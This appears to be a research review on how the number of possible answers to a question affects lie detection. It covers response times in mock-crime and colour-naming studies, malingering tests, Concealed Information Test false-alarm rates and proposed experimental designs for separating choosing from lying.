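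In a 2013 mock-crime study, Walczyk and colleagues measured how quickly students began answering both open and yes/no questions. The 138 students played applicants for a research associate job. After the fifth interview question, the interviewer left her office, and the student searched her desk and stole five dollars from an envelope. The student was then interrogated in another room, where a recorded voice asked 36 questions and a microphone picked up the start of each answer. Students had to answer quickly and keep eye contact with a member of the research team.

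The students were randomly assigned to lie or tell the truth. All of them had taken the money, so the 44 truth-tellers were confessing. Another 47 lied about the theft without having seen the questions, and 47 more had three minutes to prepare lies while looking at the nine incriminating questions. All three groups were supposed to tell the truth about everything else.

Some of the questions were yes/no, such as "Did you open up any envelopes in the desk?" Walczyk and colleagues call the rest "multiple-response". This category also includes questions that aren't open, such as "If any, which envelope, A, B, or C, had the money?" The money was in envelope A, so a liar could say B, C or none, or claim not to know. The table shows how long each group took to answer the incriminating questions.

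| | Yes/no (ms) | Multiple-response (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 471 | 638 |
| Unrehearsed liars | 513 | 881 |
| Rehearsed liars | 461 | 767 |
| Lie–truth difference, unrehearsed | 42 | 243 |
| Lie–truth difference, rehearsed | −10 | 129 |

The difference in response time between unrehearsed liars and truth-tellers was 201 milliseconds larger for multiple-response questions than for yes/no questions. Intervals calculated from the published standard deviations run from −54 to 138 milliseconds for yes/no questions and from 119 to 367 milliseconds for multiple-response questions. So unrehearsed liars were clearly slower than truth-tellers on multiple-response questions, but may not have been slower on yes/no questions.

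The interaction was statistically significant (p = .011). Walczyk and colleagues then adjusted for individual speed in two ways. The interaction remained significant when they subtracted each person's time on general questions, which everybody answered truthfully (p = .008), but not when they subtracted the time on harmless questions about the interview (p = .091).

The means barely moved in that last analysis, even though its result looks like a failure to confirm the effect. The adjusted lie–truth difference for unrehearsed liars is −49 milliseconds with yes/no questions and 140 with multiple-response ones, an interaction of 189. The subtraction made the times noisier, and the published test covers all three groups at once, including the rehearsed liars, whose interaction was smaller. This study therefore provides fairly good evidence that the difference is larger with multiple-response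 questions.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about the number of possible lies. With nine incriminating questions across two formats, each person's time for a format is based on only a few answers. If one multiple-response question was especially awkward to lie about, it could account for much of the 201-millisecond difference. Testing more students would not help, because they would all hear the same question.

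### Do slow truths explain the conflict?

Williams and colleagues suggest that the open questions in the earlier studies asked for truths that were harder to retrieve. They contrast "Do you like chocolate" with "How many credit cards do you own?" Most people can answer the first at once, but may have to count their cards to answer the second. Truth-tellers would then be slow on the open questions, so the difference between their response times and those of liars would be smaller.

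The mock-crime data support the first half of this account. The truth-tellers took 167 milliseconds longer to answer the multiple-response questions about the theft than the yes/no ones. The truth-tellers and both groups of liars also answered many harmless questions truthfully, which gives six more comparisons between the formats. In all six, truthful answers took longer with multiple-response questions, by 57 to 127 milliseconds.

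The second half doesn't follow so easily, because slower truths do not have to shrink the lie–truth difference. Truth-tellers slowed by 167 milliseconds on the incriminating questions, but unrehearsed liars slowed by 368, so the difference grew.

The term b in the sum from the first section includes retrieving the truth. It cancels out when we subtract, as long as the liar also has to retrieve the truth.

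The explanation works only if liars can skip part of the retrieval. This is plausible for the credit cards, because an honest person has to count them, while a liar can say "nine" knowing only that it is wrong. It is less plausible for the envelope, because the thief had opened it shortly before and would almost certainly remember which one it was. The questions in the earlier studies may therefore have let liars skip more of the retrieval than the questions about the theft did.

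Walczyk and colleagues also tried to make the truth easy to retrieve. Their technique, Time Restricted Integrity-Confirmation, includes telling people in advance what the next few questions will be about, so that the relevant memories are already active. But they had been testing versions of this technique since 2005, so the prompts alone probably do not explain why the result changed.

Independent evidence suggests that truth-tellers can lose more time than liars when a task gets harder. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) is a meta-analysis of 21 response-time studies with 792 participants, in which researchers imposed cognitive load, for example by giving people a second task while they answered. The standardised lie–truth difference shrank from 1.45 without the load to 1.28 with it because truths became slower. Many had hoped that the load would hurt liars most.

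An open question that makes an honest person search their memory might have a similar effect. However, the reduction in the meta-analysis was only about an eighth, whereas a second possible lie more than doubled the lie–truth difference in the colour-naming task. To hide an increase that large, searching memory would have to reduce the difference much more than the average load did.

The 2009 finding offers another explanation. If well-practised truths are harder to lie about, yes/no questions about familiar facts will produce a larger lie–truth difference than open questions about things people rarely think of, because the familiar truths are harder to suppress. Walczyk and colleagues compare this difficulty to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word such as RED printed in blue because the word comes to mind first. On this account, s differs between the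 formats, and the truth need not be any slower to retrieve.

In both explanations, the choice of questions causes the result, and the published averages are not enough to distinguish between them. Response times for each question would help, because if skipped retrieval is responsible, the lie–truth difference should be smallest for the questions that truth-tellers answer most slowly.

### What else changes with the format

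A researcher could try to match the questions more closely by asking half the participants "What colour is your hair?" and the other half "Is your hair brown?", but the questions would still differ in more than the number of possible answers. Some of these differences slow lies and truths equally, so they cancel out when truth times are subtracted from lie times, while others affect the lie–truth difference itself.

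In their 2013 review, Walczyk and colleagues classify lie-detection techniques by how open-ended the answers are and by whether the mental load is *intrinsic* (part of the task itself) or *extraneous* (added to it). This classification does not isolate the number of possible lies, because "yes" and "envelope B" both count as closed-ended answers even though their questions allow different numbers of lies. The taxonomy may help an examiner choose a technique, but two techniques from different classes will usually differ in far more than L.

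The most basic remaining difference is that the open question requires people to recall "brown", while the yes/no question only requires them to recognise it. This difference is small for hair colour but large for the name of a primary-school teacher. As with the credit cards, it changes the lie–truth difference only if a liar can answer without finishing the memory search.

Rewording an open question as a yes/no question can also change its content without anyone noticing. "What color is your hair?" can become "Is your hair brown?" or "Is your hair blond?" To lie, a woman with brown hair must reject a true description in the first case and accept a false one in the second. A study that used only true descriptions would compare the open question with only the first kind of yes/no question.

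The length and word order of a question affect how much thinking happens before timing begins. When timing begins at the end of a spoken question, a person who hears "Did you take the money from the desk?" can start preparing a reply at "money", but in "What colour is your hair?" the important word comes last. Students in the mock crime took about 470 milliseconds to give true yes/no answers, whereas the students who named coloured squares truthfully took between about 670 and 810. The students in the mock crime had probably begun preparing their answers before the questions ended. If timing begins when a written question appears, extra words instead add reading time to the measured response.

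Many yes/no tasks record a key press, but open questions usually need a spoken answer. Microphones miss some responses and detect some sounds sooner than others. In the fifth colour-naming experiment, Williams and colleagues discarded 264 responses as outliers, 256 of them because of microphone problems. The colour words served as both truths and lies in that task, so differences between their sounds should have largely cancelled out. They may not cancel out when the question is about a person's home town, because the true name and the invented one may start with different sounds. Comparing spoken open answers with key presses also introduces the difference between preparing a word and moving a finger.

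Spoken answers also vary in length, and people may take longer to start speaking when they are planning a longer phrase. In the mock crime, truth-tellers answered the multiple-response questions about the theft in an average of about 1.5 words, and unrehearsed liars used about 3. For yes/no questions, the averages were 1.1 and 1.8. Some of the liars' extra time on multiple-response questions could therefore have gone into planning how to word a lie they had already chosen.

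The two answers to a yes/no question are not equally easy to give. People tend to agree with what someone puts to them, and they usually confirm a true statement faster than they reject a false one. Every student in the mock crime had stolen the money, so the honest answer to a direct accusation was "yes" and the lie was "no". Part of the 42-millisecond difference might be the extra time it takes to say "no". A balanced set of questions, like the one in the Sheffield Lie Test, avoids this problem.

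How often each answer occurs also affects the results. In the Langleben experiment, where "yes" was rare, the standardised difference was −6.9. Suchotzki and colleagues report an interval of −8.8 to −5.0 for it, so sampling error does not explain the reversal. Open questions rarely have this problem because few answers are repeated. A researcher who compared an unbalanced yes/no task with an open one could therefore find a very large effect of format that had nothing to do with choosing a lie.

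Finally, a yes/no lie is easier to prepare. The unrehearsed liars in the mock crime had not seen the questions, but they knew they would have to lie about searching the desk and taking the money. They could decide in advance to deny everything, so even without rehearsal they had a lie ready for the yes/no questions, but not for "which envelope?" Three minutes of rehearsal sped up lies by 114 milliseconds on multiple-response questions and 52 milliseconds on yes/no questions, although neither change was significant by itself.

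These problems are hard to solve separately because fixing one can worsen another. Brennan and Hutchison had participants write down their true answers before the timed spoken test, which should make those answers easier to retrieve. But participants also saw the questions in advance, so someone who wrote down their dream car had a chance to think of a false answer before the test.

### Comparing computer tasks with interviews

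The same difficulty arises when readers compare whole bodies of research. Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 computerised studies with 3,307 participants, nearly all using tasks with two responses. The standardised lie–truth difference was 1.26. They found signs that studies with small or negative results were missing, and correcting for this lowered the difference to 1.05, which is still large. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average in the 90 studies that reported times.

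Two older reviews that covered interviews found almost no difference between lying and telling the truth. Zuckerman and colleagues reported a standardised difference of 0.13 in 1981, and DePaulo and colleagues reported one of 0.02 in 2003. People in interviews mostly answer open questions, but these results do not establish that lies are harder to detect with open questions than with yes/no questions.

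But if choosing among lies takes time, the interviews should have produced the larger difference. Either the number of possible lies has no effect outside the laboratory, or other differences between interviews and computer tasks outweigh it. Suchotzki and colleagues favour the second explanation. They point out that interviewers often used stopwatches, took only a few measurements and did not tell people to answer quickly.

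Suchotzki and colleagues' own data give little support to these explanations for the weak interview results. The standardised difference was 1.29 in studies that told participants to respond as fast as possible and 0.97 in studies that did not, a non-significant gap (p = .081). The number of trials made no detectable difference either (p = .366). However, this is not a fair test of why interviews differ, because the researchers included only computer-timed studies with at least 20 trials each for lies and truths. The conditions they blame were therefore mostly absent from the data.

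Preparation is another possible explanation. Williams and colleagues cite two reviews, published in 1981 and 2003, in which liars were slower only when they had no chance to prepare. Interview studies often give people time to prepare a story, while in a computer task with a random cue, people learn at the last moment whether to lie.

The gap between the reviews is also partly a matter of arithmetic. The standardised difference in Suchotzki and colleagues is the mean lie–truth difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. People who are slow to lie are usually slow to tell the truth as well, with a correlation of about 0.88 in most of the tasks. If r is this correlation, and lie times and truth times vary equally across people, then

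standard deviation of the difference = √(2(1 − r)) × standard deviation of the times

With r = 0.88, the square root is about 0.49, so the difference varies about half as much as the times do. A study that compares liars with a separate group of truth-tellers has to divide by the standard deviation of the times, which would reduce 1.05 to about 0.5. That is roughly halfway to the interview results, but no such conversion can raise the 0.02 far above zero.

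Even within the computer tasks, the number of possible lies explains little of the variation. Suchotzki and colleagues report the following average differences:

| Task | Studies with times | Lie–truth difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed Information Test | 32 | 49 |
| Differentiation of Deception | 8 | 106 |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | 3 | 149 |
| Sheffield Lie Test | 47 | 180 |

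Liars have one possible lie in both the Sheffield Lie Test and the usual Concealed Information Test, but the response-time differences found with the two tests are 131 milliseconds apart. In the colour-naming task, a second possible lie added 76 milliseconds. A reader who attributed the whole gap between a Concealed Information Test and a study using open questions to the number of answers could therefore badly misjudge even the rough size of that number's effect.

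Suchotzki and colleagues looked for study characteristics that would explain why the results varied so much. They coded the type of task, the pace of the trials, the proportion of lies, the participants' motivation and several other features, but not the number of possible answers. So few tasks allowed more than one lie that there would have been little to compare.

One feature that Suchotzki and colleagues did code, the proportion of truth trials, shows how comparing studies can mislead. In earlier experiments, increasing this proportion in the Sheffield Lie Test made the lie–truth difference larger. Across the pooled studies, however, the difference was smaller in those with more truths than lies (1.18) than in those with equal numbers (1.44). Suchotzki and colleagues found that studies with more truths were also more likely to urge participants to lie convincingly, and that studies that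 did so had smaller differences. Motivation may thus have hidden, and even reversed, an effect that researchers had found by changing the proportion directly. The same thing could happen if someone sorted published studies by the number of possible lies.

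## How the number of answers changes other signs of lying

Researchers also look for signs of lying in the answers themselves, such as how many are false, how a person's score compares with what guessing would produce, and whether the answers contradict one another. The number of possible answers to a question affects all of these measures, even when people lie equally often.

### Counting false answers

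People give false answers when they lie, but also when they don't know the truth and guess wrong. A larger answer space makes a wrong guess more likely. Suppose that someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and lies about a share λ of those. If they guess on the rest, the share of their answers that are false is

P(false) = kλ + (1 − k)(1 − 1/N)

The first term counts lies and the second counts wrong guesses. Someone who knows 80% of the answers (k = 0.8) and lies about a tenth of those (λ = 0.1) lies on 8% of the questions in any format, but the total number of wrong answers changes with the format.

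| Format | Lies | Wrong guesses | All false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Four choices | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| Open question | 8% | about 20% | about 28% |

A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that people lie more when questions are open.

The formula assumes that people answer every question, that guessers are equally likely to pick any of the N answers, and that people who know the truth state it unless they are lying. It also assumes that the format changes neither k nor λ. Open questions often violate the first assumption, because people can say "I don't know". In their mock-crime study, Walczyk and colleagues treated that reply as missing data when students gave it to harmless questions about the interview, which excluded honest ignorance from the results.

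Solving for λ gives the share of known answers that people lie about:

λ = [P(false) − (1 − k)(1 − 1/N)] / k

This works only if the researcher can measure k separately, for example by asking the same questions again when people have no reason to lie. The students in the mock crime filled in such a questionnaire afterwards and got an average of 16.6 of the 19 interview questions right, or 87%. If the questionnaire is forced-choice, the researcher also has to allow for lucky guesses, because someone who knows 80% of the answers will get 90% right when there are two choices.

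Small errors in k can make the estimate of λ badly wrong. If k is 0.8 but the researcher uses 0.7, the estimate falls from 10% to about 4% in the two-choice task and becomes negative in the open task. The correction is also unreliable when people know few of the answers, because it divides by k. With k = 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the rate of false answers changes the estimate of λ by five points.

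Asking similar questions in both formats removes the need to measure k only if people know the same share of the answers and lie at the same rate in both. The gap between the two rates of false answers then comes only from guessing and equals (1 − k)/2. In the table the gap is 10 points, which correctly gives k = 0.8 and λ = 0.1. But people can recognise some answers that they cannot recall, so k can be higher in the two-choice task. If they know 90% of the answers in that task and 80% in the open-ended one, and λ is still 0.1, the rates of false answers are 14% and 28%. The same calculation then wrongly gives k = 0.72 and λ = 0.

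### Scores worse than guessing

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes *symptom validity testing*, a method that began as a way to check claims of hearing loss. The examiner writes questions about details that only the police and the offender could know, and offers one true answer and one equally plausible false answer to each. A suspect who truly remembers nothing about the crime should get about half the questions right by chance. Someone who only pretends to have forgotten may do worse, and a score far below half is hard to reach without knowing which answers to avoid.

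With 50 two-choice questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average and has about a 3% chance of getting 18 or fewer. With four choices per question, a guesser gets 12.5 right on average and has about a 4.5% chance of getting 7 or fewer. A score of 12 is therefore highly suspicious on the two-choice test but normal on the four-choice test.

In an open task, guessers already score close to zero, so nobody can do noticeably worse. With two choices per question, five questions are enough to make a guesser's chance of getting every one wrong less than 5%. It takes 11 questions with four choices, 29 with ten and 299 with a hundred. *Feigning Amnesia Moderately Impairs Memory for a Mock Crime Video* describes a free-recall experiment in which people feigning amnesia reported far fewer correct details than they did in a later test, but their first accounts alone could have come from people who had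 really forgotten.

Jelicic describes a 29-year-old man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and claimed not to remember it. A forensic reconstruction of the crime provided material for 25 two-choice questions. Ten forensic psychologists chose the more plausible answer to each question, and five questions were removed because their answers were not equally plausible. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

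Someone guessing on a test of 20 two-choice questions gets six or fewer right 5.8% of the time. With four choices per question, they would average five right, so a score of six would be slightly better than chance.

People with real amnesia would score this low 5.8% of the time. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the man's amnesia was genuine, but this does not follow, because that chance also depends on how common false claims are and how many feigners score this low. If nine claims in ten were genuine and half of the feigners scored six or less, about half of the people with such scores would really have amnesia. Jelicic had other evidence against the man, including a high score on a questionnaire that detects exaggerated symptoms, and recommends combining several methods.

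Checking that the answers are equally plausible is essential, because the chance level is 1/N only if guessers have no preference. If people who knew nothing about the crime had only a 40% chance of picking the true answer to each of 20 questions, a quarter of them would get six or fewer right.

In *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 103 students. About half searched a terrorist's apartment in virtual reality and then had to deny having been there. The others explored a different apartment. Everyone then answered 20 questions about the terrorist's apartment, each by choosing between two pictures. Before the questions, an imaginary lawyer warned some students that liars give themselves away by scoring below chance.

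| | Guilty students missed | Innocent students wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 52% | 7.7% |
| Warning | 92.3% | 0% |

The groups had only 25 or 26 students each, so these rates are rough. For example, the test caught 12 of the 25 guilty students who had no warning, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 67%.

Most of the guilty students the test missed had mixed true and false answers to look as if they were guessing. Among guilty students who received no warning, the test caught 90% of those who said they had avoided the true answers but only 23% of those who had mixed true and false ones. All of the guilty students who received the warning mixed their answers.

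Two earlier studies had similar detection rates. *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* (Jelicic, Merckelbach and van Bergen, 2004) found that 59% of 39 students feigning amnesia scored below chance on 25 questions. *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder* (Merckelbach, Hauer and Rassin, 2002) found that 40% of 20 students did so on 15 questions. In both studies, students who understood the reasoning behind the test were no more likely to score at chance, which suggests that understanding the test did not help them beat it. But these students had to work out the reasoning for themselves, perhaps when they had already given too many wrong answers. A warning before the first question lets people mix right and wrong answers from the start.

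Examiners can try to catch people who mix true and false answers by counting how often they switch between the two. With two choices, a guesser switches about 50% of the time, but people trying to imitate randomness switch about 60% of the time. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019), 37 students feigned red–green colour blindness on 100 identical trials. In a random pairing of a student with a simulated guesser, the student would have the more suspicious number of switches 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a test no better than chance.

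The switching rate expected from guessing also depends on the number of possible answers, N. With four choices, guessers switch between right and wrong only 37.5% of the time (2 × ¼ × ¾), because most of their answers are wrong.

Some tests for feigned memory loss can flag scores above chance. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people see 50 line drawings and then try to recognise them. A score below 45 suggests feigning, because even patients with brain disorders usually do well. But the right cut-off also depends on the number of choices. An honest person who remembers 40 drawings and guesses on the other ten will average 45 with two choices and 42.5 with four. Adding choices without lowering the cut-off would make more honest patients look like feigners.

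### Contradictions and longer answers

An examiner can repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. If a person lies both times, chooses each lie independently and has no favourite, the two lies match with probability 1/L, where L is the number of possible lies. That is half the time with two possible lies and a tenth of the time with ten. A yes-or-no question has only one possible lie, so a person who answers "yes" and later "no" cannot have lied both times.

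Favourite lies make agreement more likely. The probability of agreement equals the sum of the squared shares of the lies. For the hair-colour pilot it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 37%, compared with 25% if all four lies were equally common. The effective number of lies cannot replace L in this calculation. In the earlier example with one favourite among 100 possible lies, using the effective number of 2.2 would give a probability of about 45%, but the real figure is 81%.

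These calculations are for liars who choose again each time, but most would try to repeat themselves. If they remembered and repeated 80% of their first lies and chose again for the rest, they would contradict themselves 10% of the time with two possible lies, 18% with ten, and never more than 20%. Rehearsal should make contradictions even rarer, however many lies are available.

Separate interviews make it harder for liars to coordinate. Walczyk and colleagues report in their review that contradictions between partners helped observers identify the liars in Vrij and colleagues' interviews about a shared lunch. Two liars who guess independently will agree about half the time on who arrived first if they consider only the two names, but about one time in eight on the colour of a shirt if they choose evenly among eight colours.

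In the mock crime, Walczyk and colleagues looked for contradictions between answers to eight pairs of related interview questions. One student answered "B" when asked which envelope held the money, but later denied opening any envelopes. Truth-tellers contradicted themselves 0.00 times on average, unrehearsed liars 0.34 times and rehearsed liars 0.59 times (p = .055).

Contradictions were rare even among liars, who were told to keep their answers consistent. On average, unrehearsed liars contradicted themselves in about 4% of the pairs and rehearsed liars in about 7%. If liars had answered the envelope question by choosing evenly among "B", "C", "none" and "I don't know", half of their answers would have contradicted a later denial of opening any envelopes. Most liars evidently avoided this, perhaps by denying everything. When questions are related, the number of possible lies that fit the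 person's other answers matters as well as L.

Rehearsed liars contradicted themselves most, which is surprising because rehearsal had reduced contradictions in the 2009 study. Walczyk and colleagues suggest that these students had prepared answers to the nine questions about the theft but not to the other interview questions. However, both questions in seven of the eight pairs seem to be about the search, the envelopes or the stolen money, and the students would have seen those questions in advance. The difference between the two groups of liars may be due to chance.

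Walczyk and colleagues consider the liars' longer answers the best single cue to lying in their study. The table shows the average number of words in answers about the theft.

| | Yes/no | Multiple-response |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Unrehearsed liars | 1.80 | 3.03 |
| Rehearsed liars | 1.95 | 3.62 |

Unrehearsed liars used 0.66 more words than truth-tellers on yes/no questions (58% more) and 1.50 more on multiple-response questions (98% more). The interaction between question type and group was significant (p = .001).

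The liars' longer answers could come from rejecting the premise of the question rather than from choosing among many possible lies. "How much money did you take out of the office?" presupposes a theft. A student who confesses can say "five dollars", but a liar may need a sentence such as "I didn't take any money". An innocent person would need the same sentence, but the study had no innocent participants.

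Rehearsed liars also used more words than truth-tellers on harmless interview questions, which everyone was supposed to answer truthfully, so some of the extra words had nothing to do with individual lies. When Walczyk and colleagues subtracted each person's average for those questions, liars still gave longer answers than truth-tellers to multiple-response questions about the theft, but not to yes/no questions. Lies were slightly longer after three minutes of rehearsal, which would fit the idea that people add detail to a lie when they prepare it, but the difference was not significant.

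Four cues together correctly classified 84% of the truth-tellers and unrehearsed liars. The cues were contradictions, answer length for each question type, and response time for multiple-response questions only. Walczyk and colleagues do not report testing this combination on new participants, so its accuracy elsewhere would probably be lower than 84%.

### What a detected lie reveals

An examiner who knows that a yes/no answer is false also knows the truth. If a suspect falsely says "no" when asked whether the money is in the house, it must be there. If the examiner instead asks where the money is and the suspect falsely says "in the garage", the examiner can rule out only the garage.

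With N possible answers, one of which is true, a detected lie leaves N − 1 possible truths. If the examiner initially considered all N answers equally likely, detecting the lie provides log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits of information. That is 1 bit with two answers, 0.42 with four and 0.15 with ten. An answer the examiner knows to be true provides log₂ N bits, so with two possible answers a detected lie is as informative as the truth.

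This difference matters more when the examiner is unsure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an answer is a lie, and the other answers are equally likely to be true. With two choices, the other answer has an 80% chance of being true. With four choices, each other answer has about a 27% chance, not much more than the 20% for the answer the person gave. With ten choices, each other answer has only about a 9% chance, so the person's answer is more likely to be true than any other single answer, although it is probably a lie.

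Lies can be more informative when people stay close to the truth. If a suspect changes the time of a meeting as little as possible, the false time suggests that the real one was not much earlier or later. An examiner who relies on this has to know how people choose their lies, because a time named at random gives no clue to the real one.

### False alarms in the Concealed Information Test

In the polygraph form of the Concealed Information Test, an innocent person has about a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true item when there are five equally plausible items. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* reports that questions usually have four or five items.

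Examiners reduce the risk of a false alarm by asking about several details. Suppose they classify a person as guilty if the true item produces the strongest reaction on at least four of six questions. If reactions to different questions are independent, the false-alarm rates are as follows.

| Items per question | One question | At least four of six questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 4 | 25% | 3.8% |
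| 5 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The false-alarm rate also depends on the scoring rule. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026) describes a study that used the scoring method of David Lykken, the psychologist who introduced the test. A question scores two points if the true item produces the strongest reaction and one point if it produces the second strongest. If examiners classify anyone with at least half of the maximum score as guilty, a test of six questions has a false-alarm rate of about 17% with five items per question, about 31% with four, and 100% with two. With two items, the true item always comes first or second, so everyone gets at least half of the maximum score.

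The test can still perform well in practice. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, it detected 88% of the guilty participants in Lykken's first experiment and misclassified none of the innocent ones. But a false-alarm rate from one laboratory test does not apply to a test with a different number of items, questions or points needed to fail.

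All of these calculations assume that innocent people do not tend to react more strongly to the true item. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* makes the same assumption, stating that they are expected to respond unsystematically. The assumption fails if the true item stands out. An example question in *It's a match!?* asks whether a bank robber fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. The true answer is "by car", which many innocent people might also consider the most likely. If a third of them reacted most strongly to it, the question would have the same false-alarm rate as a question with three items. Six such questions would raise the rate under the four-of-six rule from 1.7% to 10%.

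Adding more items reduces false alarms but can also make guilty people harder to detect. The true item has to produce a stronger reaction than every other item, and each irrelevant item added is another that could produce the strongest reaction. Extra items also don't protect an innocent person who has learned the true detail from the news or the police, since that person can recognise it among any number of alternatives.

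## Experimental designs that separate the number of answers from lying

To find out how much lying and choosing an answer each contribute to a lie–truth difference, a researcher has to vary them separately. The table lists seven ways to do this, in the order a researcher would probably consider them. "Proposal" marks a suggestion made in this report that has no results yet.

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Status |
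|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty crossed with number of answers | Question, stimuli, way of answering | Lie or truth; number of possible lies | Run |
| 2. Matched-truth control | The same | Lie or truth; number of acceptable answers, true or false | Proposal; the truth half exists in studies without lying |
| 3. Assigned lie | Set of stimuli | Whether the liar has a choice | Proposal; a close relative exists |
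| 4. False answers with nobody to deceive | Question, false answers available | Whether there is someone to mislead | Run; varying the number of lies as well is a proposal |
| 5. One set of questions in several formats | Content, spoken answers | Format | Proposal |
| 6. Graded series | Task | One, two, three, five or eight possible lies | Proposal; run only up to four |
| 7. Prepared lies | Type of question | Whether the lie is ready in advance | Run; preparing truths equally is a proposal |

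### Crossing honesty with the number of possible lies

The simplest design has four conditions. Participants lie and tell the truth about the same kind of stimulus, with one possible lie on some trials and several on others. If having more possible lies slows lying but not truth-telling, the content of the questions cannot be the reason, because the question is the same in all four conditions.

Williams and colleagues ran this design with coloured squares. Each student did 100 trials with two colours and 102 with three. They rotated the pair of colours in the two-colour block across students, so an especially easy colour to name could not favour either condition. The lie–truth difference was 76 milliseconds larger with three colours. If people might approach an easy block and a hard block differently, it is better to mix trials with one and two possible lies in the same block, as in their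 fifth experiment. However, barring one colour as a lie gives participants an extra rule to remember.

The design still has two problems. Only liars have to choose an answer, and with two colours they can learn to swap one for the other.

### Giving truth-tellers a choice

The matched-truth control addresses the first problem. On some truth trials, the square is half red and half blue, so an honest participant has to choose between two true answers. The other trials are unchanged.

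Suppose that the experiment produces these invented means:

| | One acceptable answer (ms) | Several acceptable answers (ms) | Cost of choosing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 800 | 870 | 70 |
| Lie | 860 | 930 | 70 |

Choosing adds 70 milliseconds whether the answers are true or false, so that delay isn't specific to lying. Lying itself adds 60 milliseconds in both columns. Without the two-coloured squares, the researcher could compare the 930 milliseconds only with the 800, and might attribute the whole 130-millisecond difference to lying.

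If liars instead took 990 milliseconds when they had several lies to choose from, choosing would add 130 milliseconds for liars and 70 for truth-tellers. The extra 60 milliseconds would be specific to choosing a lie. Liars might need that time because they have to hold back the truth while they choose, or because they check whether each lie would be believed.

The next table gives the pattern that each hypothesis predicts, again with 800 milliseconds for one truth and 860 for one lie.

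| Hypothesis | Several truths (ms) | Several lies (ms) | Cost specific to choosing a lie (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing takes no time | 800 | 860 | 0 |
| Choosing takes everyone the same time | 870 | 930 | 0 |
| Choosing slows only liars | 800 | 930 | 70 |
| Choosing slows everyone, but liars more | 870 | 990 | 60 |
| Liars choose while they are suppressing the truth | 870 | 890 | −40 |

The first two hypotheses give the same zero in the last column, so the researcher needs to look at all four means, not just the interaction. The last hypothesis follows from the idea that the stages of lying can overlap. If a liar can start choosing before the truth is fully suppressed, some of the choosing happens during suppression, and choosing appears to take a liar less time than an honest person. The −40 is only an example, since the size would depend on how much the stages overlap.

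No published experiment appears to have included all four conditions. But psychologists have often compared free and forced choices in tasks where nobody lies, and these studies show what to expect in the truthful conditions.

The closest experiment is in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), in which 49 adults saw balloons with one colour or two. Participants pressed a key as soon as they had settled on a colour, then reported which one. They took about 0.86 seconds with one colour and 1.10 seconds with two, so having a choice added about 240 milliseconds.

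Other tasks show delays at least as large. In *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement*, people took 567 milliseconds on average to press a button when directed and 807 when they had a choice. In *Are freely chosen actions generated by stimulus codes or effect codes?*, forced responses took 466 milliseconds, while free ones took 726 or 823 depending on the type of trial.

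These delays are more than three times the 71 milliseconds that a second possible lie added in the colour-naming task. The tasks differ too much, however, to conclude that choosing is easier for liars. Fong and colleagues set no deadline, and they asked participants to imagine collecting balloons in a range of colours for a party, which encourages people to think about which colour they want. A two-coloured balloon also takes longer to look at. Still, the results make it unlikely that choosing slows only liars.

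According to *Drinking the waters of Lethe*, free choices may be slower because enough evidence for one option takes longer to accumulate. Fong and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that signals that build up gradually before a decision had much the same shape in free and forced choices, with no reliable difference in size. If choosing a colour freely uses the same process as identifying one, choosing a false colour may well use it too.

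The main weakness of the two-coloured square is its larger display, because some of a truth-teller's extra 70 milliseconds could be spent looking rather than choosing. One solution is to use two-coloured squares on the trials with one true answer as well, and mark the half to be named. But the truth-teller then has to ignore the other colour, which would slow those trials and make choosing seem faster than it is. The two versions err in opposite directions, so running both should give an upper and a lower estimate of how long choosing takes.

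*The benefit of choice on task performance* describes a design that avoids the problem by using only plain colours. Red requires the left key, green requires the right key, and blue allows either. Adding instructions to lie would turn it into another matched-truth control, but participants would be using a newly learned code, so their response times might rise with the number of colours even on trials that offered no choice.

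Researchers must also check that truth-tellers are really choosing. In *Are freely chosen actions generated by stimulus codes or effect codes?*, people chose the response that matched the position of a stimulus 68.6% of the time. In *The choice is yours*, people tended to repeat their previous response even with four available. Habits like these reduce the effective number of true answers. Experimenters should therefore randomise which colour is on the left and record which one people name, to avoid comparing truth-tellers who have an easy default with liars who have none.

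### Telling the liar which lie to use

Assigning the lie addresses the other weakness of the original experiment, which is that people can learn to lie by swapping one colour for the other. The experimenter uses three colours but tells the liar which one to say. "The other colour" then no longer identifies the answer, so if lies are still fast when there is no choice, choosing is what slows people down.

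If the cue LIE is replaced with one that names the lie, such as LIE: GREEN, the participant could say "green" without looking at the square. The truth might never come to mind, and the researcher would be timing how fast people can say a word they have ready. Showing the word together with the square doesn't help much, because adults read colour words aloud faster than they name colours.

A better way is to bar one colour as a lie and change the barred colour from trial to trial. A message on the screen names the barred colour. If it is green, a liar who then sees a red square can only say "blue". If it is red, the liar can say "green" or "blue". Participants have to look at the square, and they cannot learn a fixed false answer for each colour. Truth-tellers see the same messages but can ignore them.

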